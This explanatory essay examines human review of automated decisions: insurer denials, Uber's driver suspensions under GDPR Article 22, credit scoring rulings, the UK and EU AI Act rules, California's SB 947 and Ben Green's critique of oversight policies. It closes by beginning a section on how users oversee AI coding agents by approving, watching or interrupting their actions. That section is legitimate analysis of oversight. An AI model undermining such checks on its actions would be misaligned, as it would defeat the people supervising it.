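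Of the claims for completed care that insurers refused to pay, 18% met the rules. Most of these refusals in the sample happened because staff overlooked documents or misread rules, or because software was programmed incorrectly. One insurer's policy was to have staff check certain claims manually, but a programming error let the software decide them alone. The insurer thought the same error might have affected 163 other claims. It found the problem only because the auditors had asked for the file.

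By the break-even rule, a second reviewer for prior authorization denials wouldn't have to be very accurate. If she wrongly overturned 4% of the justified denials, she would still correct more errors than she created as long as she overturned 27% of the unjustified ones.

CMS also checks a sample of denials when it audits insurers, but it doesn't calculate what share were inappropriate, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. If CMS drew those samples at random, it could publish an error rate every year.

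### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The governor signed the law on 28 September 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so insurers must also follow it when they review claims after the patient has received care, as Cigna did with PxDx claims.

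California already required a clinician to make these denials, and Cigna's doctors were clinicians. More usefully, the law now requires the clinician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. That seems hard to do in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. The law also bars software from basing its determination solely on data about a group of patients, and it lets regulators inspect the software.

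SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case. Its time limits only require insurers to decide quickly, within five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Its provisions on AI don't require insurers to record whether the clinician opened the file or how long she spent on it. A patient who receives a denial still can't tell whether anyone read her records, although the insurer must give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible.

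Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 restricting the use of AI in denials. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, but it too sets no minimum time for the review. Such state laws probably don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because the federal law that ended most of the claims against UnitedHealth overrides most state regulation of them.

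A minimum review time would be a crude safeguard, since a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. It would still make denials more expensive. If Cigna had to spend a few hundred dollars to deny a claim and save $135, it would have good reason to pay the claim, as it did before PxDx. But it would also pay for some unnecessary tests, and its customers would bear the cost through higher premiums.

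Regulators could test the review more directly by asking insurers for the number of denials each doctor signs, which Cigna has tracked in scorecards, and a log of the files each doctor opened. They could also add some plainly unjustified denials to the queue to see whether doctors who open the files read them.

Some states have instead reduced the number of services that need prior authorization. Massachusetts examined detailed data from insurers and then banned prior authorization for many services from in-network doctors and clinics, including some that insurers nearly always approved, according to KFF. Iowa now requires the organisations that review requests to drop prior authorization for services that meet certain criteria. Patients who need these services no longer depend on a clinician's review or on their own willingness to appeal.

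## Uber's driver suspensions and the European rule on automated decisions

California lets only clinicians refuse care on medical grounds, while the European Union restricts automated decisions in every sector. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers before a human had looked at their cases, and for telling drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed.

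### What Uber's software did

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked its European drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. When the software detected signs of fraud or a rating that was too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the driver's ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. These details come from *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Deactivated drivers couldn't take rides, so their income from Uber stopped at once.

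The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and trips that a driver had accepted without intending to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. As in Michigan, the software had to infer intentions from records, and a driver who goes around a closed road may leave the same record as one who takes a longer route to raise the fare.

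The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The complaint went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The Dutch regulator found two breaches: Uber had made automated decisions about drivers with a "complete absence of human intervention" (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026), and it had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that drivers couldn't properly understand or challenge what had happened to them without enough information about the reasons.

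Uber disputes some of the regulator's findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, whether for fraud or for low ratings. The regulator found that software did permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings, so the courts may have to settle what happened. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives a weaker version of Uber's denial, saying that the company no longer deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber also objects that the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

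Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers a single year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is misleading to divide the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver. The regulator has not published its own count, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The fine also depends heavily on the size of the company. The GDPR caps it at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the regulator imposed a little under half of that.

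### The conditions and exceptions in Article 22

Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. An organisation must have made a decision about someone, software must have made it alone, and the outcome must have a legal effect on the person or affect her "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 would cover the refusal Marta received if nobody checked it before the agency sent it. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Uber's deactivations also had such an effect because drivers could no longer earn money on the platform. The automatic removal of a YouTube video that nobody has watched presumably doesn't, but the deletion of a channel that someone earns a living from might.

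A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

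Marta's agency has no contract with her, and her consent would hardly be free if withholding it meant getting no help with her rent. So unless a law authorises automated refusals, the agency's software can't lawfully refuse her claim on its own, even if the refusal is correct.

EU regulators read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the EU's Court of Justice has taken the same view. If people had to invoke it, Article 22 would protect only those who knew software had made the decision and were willing to complain. They might be a small minority, as in Michigan and US health insurance.

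### Why a later appeal does not make the decision lawful

Uber emphasises that drivers can dispute suspensions. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted by Rijo that "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Article 22 provides for human intervention after a decision only as a safeguard where an exception already allows a fully automated decision. If the chance to appeal meant that a decision was not fully automated, Article 22 would not cover any decision with the required safeguards, and its exceptions would serve no purpose.

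The order of review and suspension also determines who bears the cost of waiting for a reviewer. If the reviewer must approve a suspension first, the driver keeps earning until she reaches his file, and Uber risks keeping a driver who is cheating. If the software suspends him first, he loses income while he waits, and Uber has less reason to hire enough reviewers.

Suppose a reviewer needs two days to reach a case. If Uber suspended an honest driver during that time, it would cost him €240, and if it let a cheating driver keep working, it would cost passengers €40 in overcharges. By the formula used for YouTube's removals, suspending a driver before review does less expected harm only if the chance that he is cheating is above 240/(240 + 40), or about 86%. Halving the wait would halve both losses but leave the threshold unchanged.

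If the software flagged a driver for possibly assaulting passengers, waiting for human review could be far more harmful than a wrongful suspension. Article 22 has no exception for emergencies, so a company would have to rely on the contract exception or on a law to suspend the driver automatically. The lack of an emergency exception is a reasonable objection to the rule, but it is much less persuasive when the driver is flagged for a suspicious detour or a low rating.

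In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would widen the contract exception. An organisation could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A company in Uber's position would then have a better chance of lawfully suspending drivers before offering human review.

The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the member states' first draft, which, according to its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks between the EU institutions come next. The present Article 22 remains in force until those talks produce a law. The UK has already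 replaced its own version with one that permits most of the automated decisions it covers, subject to safeguards.

### What counts as human involvement

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes EU guidelines that require human oversight to be more than "just a token gesture".

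The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023, in a separate case. Uber had permanently deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and said that its risk team had examined their cases. A lower court accepted that explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. It ordered Uber to explain the logic behind the decisions. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

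The 2023 ruling is a reason for caution about Uber's present defence, which is again that humans reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud. They may have, but a written policy of human review doesn't show what the reviewers did. A court would need to know what they looked at, what they were allowed to change and whether they ever disagreed with the software.

In its draft guide, the Dutch regulator asks whether reviewers have more information than the software, or can at least obtain it. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist appointment. In another, a delivery service's software uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. A reviewer reads each complaint to judge whether it is specific and serious, because a vague one may be an attempt to harass the delivery person.

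Low driver ratings at Uber pose the same problem. A reviewer who sees only a driver's average rating can do little more than repeat the software's comparison with a threshold. If she can also read passengers' comments and ask the driver for his account, she might discover that the passengers were complaining about traffic or his accent.

The regulator warns that a decision might still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot decide which other facts matter. Michigan's investigators would probably have failed this test in many cases, since they applied the program's rules to wages the program had averaged. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials without opening the files, would almost certainly have failed. Allegheny's screeners would be much more likely to pass, because they heard the call and often overrode the software's default.

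Reviewers may also have the information but feel unable to use it. In the draft guide, an interviewer thinks an applicant lacks leadership qualities, but doubts her view because software has given his cover letter a 9. She can't express her impression as precisely as the software's score. In another example, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final guide in July 2025, also mentions time pressure and unclear systems.

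In its draft guide, the regulator points out that human reviewers may have biases that software lacks, and that asking people for more information can affect them badly. It presents the guide as a tool for designing reviews and acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, in the final guide, the regulator still expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the software's inputs.

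An organisation could produce better evidence by testing its reviewers with planted errors. If Uber gave its staff 50 test suspensions of drivers with obvious explanations for their detours, and they approved all 50, it would be hard to argue that their review was meaningful. Catching most of the errors would be more convincing evidence than a job description, though it would not prove that the review complied with Article 22.

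### When the score itself is the decision

The European rule on automated decisions may still apply when a human is involved at the end, if the outcome depends heavily on a score that another organisation calculated. The Court of Justice ruled this way in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to give the details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions.

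The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. Without this ruling, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had made no decision. According to a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the ruling applies even if a human takes the final decision.

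The court did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. Suppose a bank's staff follow a credit score in 97% of applications. That figure alone doesn't show whether they check the files, as with the Spanish police and VioGén. The Dutch regulator's guide would treat careful and careless staff very differently, but the outcome depends heavily on the score either way, so it is unclear whether careful review would take the score outside Article 22. A more accurate score might even be more likely to count as a decision, because good reviewers would depart from it less often.

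A bank could reduce that risk by giving its staff evidence that the score leaves out, such as a new employment contract, and the authority to lend based on it. The best results at the child-abuse hotline and in Colorado also came from reviewers who had their own information, so in this case the legal test and the evidence on accuracy support the same design.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on a related practice, public bodies' use of software to select people for further checks. According to the Dutch government, the regulator concluded that such selection needs no specific law if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. Marta's agency could therefore let software send her claim to a caseworker. But if the software stopped payments she was already receiving as soon as it selected her for a check, the selection would have a consequence before anyone had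 looked at her case, which was also the defect in Uber's fraud suspensions.

A later ruling helps people find out how a score affected them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided a case (C-203/22) about an Austrian woman whom an automated credit check had prevented from getting a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. Rijo reports that the court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. That May, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation that met this standard.

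The Dutch regulator has since drafted rules on what an explanation should contain, when the person should receive it and how the organisation should present it, which Hogan Lovells describes in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Without an explanation, a driver who appeals has to guess which trip looked suspicious, and the reviewer gets a general denial instead of specific evidence, such as a photograph of a closed road.

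### Job applicants whom nobody sees

In November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National regulators that volunteer to take part will examine tools that screen candidates and check whether employers respect the ban on solely automated decisions and applicants' right to information about them.

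An employer can review some job applications carefully and still leave most decisions to software. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A manager reads the top 20 applications closely, interviews six people and hires someone the software ranked 14th. The software has still rejected the other 480 applicants unless somebody also looks at their applications. The GDPR gives recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of a significant automated decision.

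The manager's disagreement with the ranking doesn't help either, because she can reorder only the applicants she sees. If the software marked down everyone with a gap in their employment history, she might never meet an applicant who could make her question the rule. An employer could also ask her to read a random 20 of the other applications. This audit might reveal a bad rule, but the remaining 460 applications would still be unread.

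Rejected applicants also have little reason to suspect that software made the decision, since employers rejected most applicants long before they used software. The French drivers, by contrast, knew they had lost their accounts, and they could find each other. In a coordinated investigation, regulators can ask employers how their tools work without waiting for a complaint.

### Accountability without an accuracy standard

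Article 22 makes the organisation that uses the software responsible for it. Uber can't meet its obligations by naming an employee who was supposed to check the suspensions, and the regulator fined the company rather than its staff. The SCHUFA ruling can extend this responsibility to a company that supplies a score. In Michigan, by contrast, the two officials had immunity, and the contractors argued that they had only followed the agency's instructions.

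However, the rule has so far been little help to a driver who couldn't pay his rent after a suspension in 2019. The drivers don't receive the fine. They would need to win compensation separately, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action. Enforcement has also been slow. The complaint dates from 2020 and the fine from 2026, and Newman reports that Uber's appeals could take several more years.

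The case also provides almost no evidence of how often the software was wrong. Neither of the regulator's findings depends on whether a suspended driver was honest. Suspending a driver who had cheated would still be unlawful if no human had reviewed the decision first and no exception applied. Uber put the number of deactivations at 126, but only an audit of the suspensions could show how many of those drivers deserved to lose their accounts.

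The GDPR separately requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Marta could use that duty to have the outdated job removed from her records, which might fix her claim more reliably than having another reviewer check the same register. But Article 22 sets no maximum error rate for software and no minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch.

An agency can therefore comply with Article 22 and make more mistakes. In the worked example, Marta's agency made more errors when its reviewer read every claim than when the software decided alone, because reading the grants added errors. It made far fewer when she read only the refusals. Article 22 may not allow the agency to review only refusals without a specific law, because its wording mentions legal effects without limiting them to harmful ones. On a strict reading, it also covers decisions in the applicant's favour, so the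 agency would need either a reviewer for every grant or a law that lets software approve claims alone.

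## Laws that require a human check, and the objection that they protect the wrong party

The UK has lifted the Article 22 ban for most decisions that software makes alone. The new UK rules, the EU's AI Act and a California employment law all provide for a human check, but at different points.

| Law | Who must act | When | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation that makes the decision | After the decision, if the person asks for a human | She received no information about the decision, or could not reach a human |
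| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer, who builds in the means of oversight, and the organisation using the system, which appoints the overseers | Before the system goes on the market, and while it runs | Overseers can't override or stop the system, or lack training or authority |
| California's SB 947 | The employer, through a human reviewer | Before discipline or dismissal | The employer can't show that anyone corroborated the software's output |

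### The UK: decide first, offer a human afterwards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organisation may now let software alone make most significant decisions about a person. The organisation must tell her about these decisions and let her give her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For these, the organisation needs her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or legal authority.

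If Marta lived in the UK, the agency's software could refuse her claim overnight, provided the agency told her and offered her a human review. In the worked example, review on appeal barely reduced the number of errors. Letting software issue the grants and having a reviewer sign only the refusals worked far better. The new articles let the agency choose either arrangement.

The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". If a caseworker spends two minutes on each recommendation and a court accepts this as meaningful, the agency no longer owes Marta a further review under Article 22C, although benefits law may still give her an appeal. An organisation can therefore reduce its obligations by adding reviewers, even if they catch few errors.

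The Act barely defines "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The minister could use that power to demand that reviewers see evidence the software lacks, or to accept a quick signature.

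The same Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect who knows nothing about the decision therefore gets a review that Marta would get only by asking. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore avoid that label if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it.

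Marta could prove a breach fairly easily if the agency never told her about the decision or ignored her request for a human. It would be harder if someone replied after glancing at the same tax register, because Article 22C requires "human intervention" but doesn't say it must be "meaningful". In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance that may settle what that intervention must involve.

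### The EU AI Act: build the system so that someone can stop it

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

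The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

For most systems, neither article requires a human to look at each decision. Marta's agency might comply by appointing a well-trained supervisor who watches the refusal rate and can halt the run but would never notice Marta's claim. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, so the agency would probably need a reviewer.

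The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. If each missed 40% of false matches, like the reviewer in the worked example, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 16%. Each would also reject 4% of correct matches, so together they would block about 8%. But two people comparing the same photographs will probably share some mistakes, which would let more than 16% of false matches through. The EU or a member state can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

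Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Marta's agency could therefore install new software in November 2027 and not have to comply for more than two and a half years.

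The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it probably would not cover a program like Michigan's MiDAS, which applied fixed rules. The UK's articles are not limited to this kind of software.

A regulator could establish some breaches by inspecting the system, for instance if it had no way to reverse an output. For others, the regulator would have to look at the staff. An overseer who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 demands. The logs may record what the system did but not what the overseer read or considered.

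### California: corroborate before dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal at work. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) calls it the first such law in the United States.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

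If a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner was idle for 90 minutes, a reviewer who calls his supervisor might learn that the scanner had broken. But the law also lets her corroborate the decision by checking the scanner's log, which the software also used, and there she will find the same 90 idle minutes. Michigan's staff made this kind of mistake when they checked fraud accusations against averaged wages.

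An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". It also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions, a ban the final law leaves out.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which summarises successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators also removed workers' right to sue, so only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. An employee can ask for a description of the data behind the decision, whereas earlier versions entitled him to a copy of the last 12 months of data. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation" from the main provisions. The law therefore probably won't help ride-hailing drivers, whom California generally treats as independent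 contractors.

The most useful provision may be the one that shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of what its reviewer checked could struggle to do either.

The law doesn't define "primarily". An employer that relies primarily on software must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone the employee can contact. If the employer believes its manager made the decision, it won't send the notice, and the employee may never learn there was anything to report.

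The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation costs $100 in staff time, the penalty alone makes skipping it more expensive on average only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. The authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the risk to a large employer is probably greater.

### Why Green thinks these rules backfire

All three laws assume that a suitable human can spot the software's mistakes. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people usually can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise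 makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

Part of his evidence is the research on automation bias, which training reduces but does not eliminate. That is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. In London, police judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake with software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, overriding its recommendations to release people. Several studies also found judges harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

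Green also thinks the reviewer's job is badly designed. An agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to recognise its errors. Recognising those errors can be harder for them than making the prediction. Explaining the software's output to them doesn't reliably help.

Even if a reviewer can't find the system's errors, her presence may persuade critics that it is safe. Green's main legal example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges, when sentencing a defendant, to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about them and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without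 the score.

Green finds this reasoning contradictory. Judges have no reason to look at the score if it may not change any sentence. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court must then ask whether it is good enough to do so. If an agency trusts an algorithm only with frequent human overrides, he thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

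The evidence on human ability is now more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Michigan's investigators and Cigna's doctors fit his argument. But Allegheny's screeners, as Green acknowledges, overrode mistaken labels more often than correct ones, and radiologists found cancers that software had missed. Some of the experiments he relies on tested laypeople who had no information of their own, as in Zurich. His advice to alter an algorithm that ignores relevant facts also has limits, because some facts, such as what a caller tells the hotline, emerge only when someone talks to the people involved.

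Green's concern about legitimacy applies even when reviewers are competent. Suppose a city uses facial recognition to track people who attend protests, and its officers catch every false match. The surveillance would be accurate, but people could still object that the city shouldn't be doing it. Green argues that better oversight would make such a system harder to oppose.

### Evidence before use

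Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting software decide alone. An agency would have to justify a high-stakes system before using it. It would first have to check that the use doesn't cross a red line, such as violating fundamental rights. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous testing and openness about how the algorithm works, and the standard is higher when the stakes are higher.

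| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with software where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only humans, with software where research shows a benefit |

Marta's rent scheme has a fixed income limit, so most claims need little discretion. About 99% of the software's grants are correct, and Green's approach would probably allow it to issue them without human review. A third of its refusals are wrong, which suggests that humans should decide those until the agency fixes the software. Fraud findings in Michigan depended on intent, and the program's method was unsound, so only humans should have made them.

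An agency that wants to combine people and software would also need evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. If they can't oversee the software or don't make better decisions with it, the agency would not be allowed to combine them. A large enough test at Marta's agency could have shown that having the reviewer read every claim would add errors. Because people's use of a tool can change over time, the agency would have to keep monitoring the combination after launch.

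The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a public consultation like the one that precedes new regulations.

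The approval stage is the weaker part of the proposal. Elected bodies may care little about people accused of benefits fraud, and Michigan's legislature used some of the penalty money to balance the state budget. A council vote also doesn't suit a private employer or insurer, although a regulator could still demand the evidence.

Green also holds software to a higher standard of proof than the people it would assist. The court attorneys in Los Angeles missed serious defects without software, and nobody had required the court to prove that their review worked. Green points out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms. But the agency will keep making its current mistakes while it gathers evidence, so it should measure those too.

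### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about blame draws on Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's roles in automated systems and described a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, but this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

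One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish drew attention to the role of automation, which had given pilots little practice at flying by hand and left them to take over when the instruments were unreliable.

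Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed the officers and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. Representatives of the companies behind the system also blamed the officers. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

Even careful officers would have struggled with an error rate that high. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. An investigator who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept all four correct ones would still let through about ten innocent people. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the suppliers were responsible for putting such a system into use.

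A nominal reviewer can also protect an organisation before anything goes wrong. SmarterArticles cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who uses the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise automated decisions that a human merely rubber-stamps. If a court accepts the rubber stamp as human involvement, rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". The company later denied that software dismissed people and said that supervisors could override the process. An unused power to override wouldn't satisfy SB 947, but a supervisor who checked the score against the productivity data might.

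The law seldom holds the reviewer responsible. SB 947 penalises the employer, and the AI Act's duties fall on developers and the organisations that use their systems. The Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than its staff, and in Michigan the state paid the settlement. Reviewers are more likely to be blamed for a system's failures in disciplinary hearings and press statements. Most discipline stays private, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

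### The case for keeping the requirement

A reviewer who misses many errors can still help someone challenge a decision, because a court can ask what the reviewer did. The drivers in the Amsterdam case won partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualified its risk team to review their deactivations. Without a legal distinction between human and automated decisions, Uber wouldn't have needed to defend the quality of its review.

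This works only if the employee can reach someone who knows the case. SB 947 requires employers to give the employee a contact, who need not be the reviewer. The packer might reach someone in human resources who can only read his score back to him. The reviewer's name and a record of what she checked would help him more, because he could then point out that nobody had asked about the scanner.

Another reply is that people deserve a human decision even if it is no more accurate. Green cites the argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also cites a sceptic who thinks a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

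In the worked example, reading every claim raised the total from 550 errors to 598, and 72 more people were wrongly refused. Someone who cares about dignity might accept these extra errors, but the 72 people refused might not. An official who signs Marta's refusal without reading her form also does little for her dignity. The dignity argument best supports giving her a hearing before a refusal, when she has something to explain. People whose claims the agency approves probably have less need to be heard.

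Defenders of these laws can also answer that poor oversight calls for better rules. Article 26 already requires competence, training, authority and support. None of the three laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, but legislators could add these limits. Green agrees that oversight can probably improve. He mentions experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision, and he suggests that software could give them useful information instead of a recommendation. The safety net in German breast screening uses the first idea, since radiologists judge the images before any warning appears.

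A stronger rule could require reviewers to have evidence from outside the system, as California's "independent investigation" requirement might have done. It could also require organisations to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. The UK's minister could declare that review without outside evidence isn't meaningful. EU regulators might read the words "effectively overseen" in Article 14 as a reason to ask developers for test results.

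Suppose Marta's agency ran such a test and found that no reviewer it could afford was good enough. Green would not let it use a reviewer to justify an untrustworthy system. Under the UK's rules, it could drop the reviewer, keep the software and tell Marta that she may ask for a human review after the refusal.

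## AI coding agents: approving each action or watching and interrupting

In the earlier cases, a reviewer looked at one decision about one person. The user of an AI coding agent may have to judge a hundred small actions in an afternoon, most of which mean little on their own.

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take a goal in plain language and choose the steps themselves. Suppose a programmer at Marta's agency asks one to stop the benefits software from counting jobs claimants have left. The agent searches the code, rewrites the income rule, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

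### Where the user can step in

| Position | What the user judges | What the agent has already done |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or edit | Everything before that action |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | Usually only reading and searching |
| Watching and interrupting | A stream of actions | Everything up to the interruption |
| Checking the finished work | The new code and its test results | Everything, though the code may not be in use yet |

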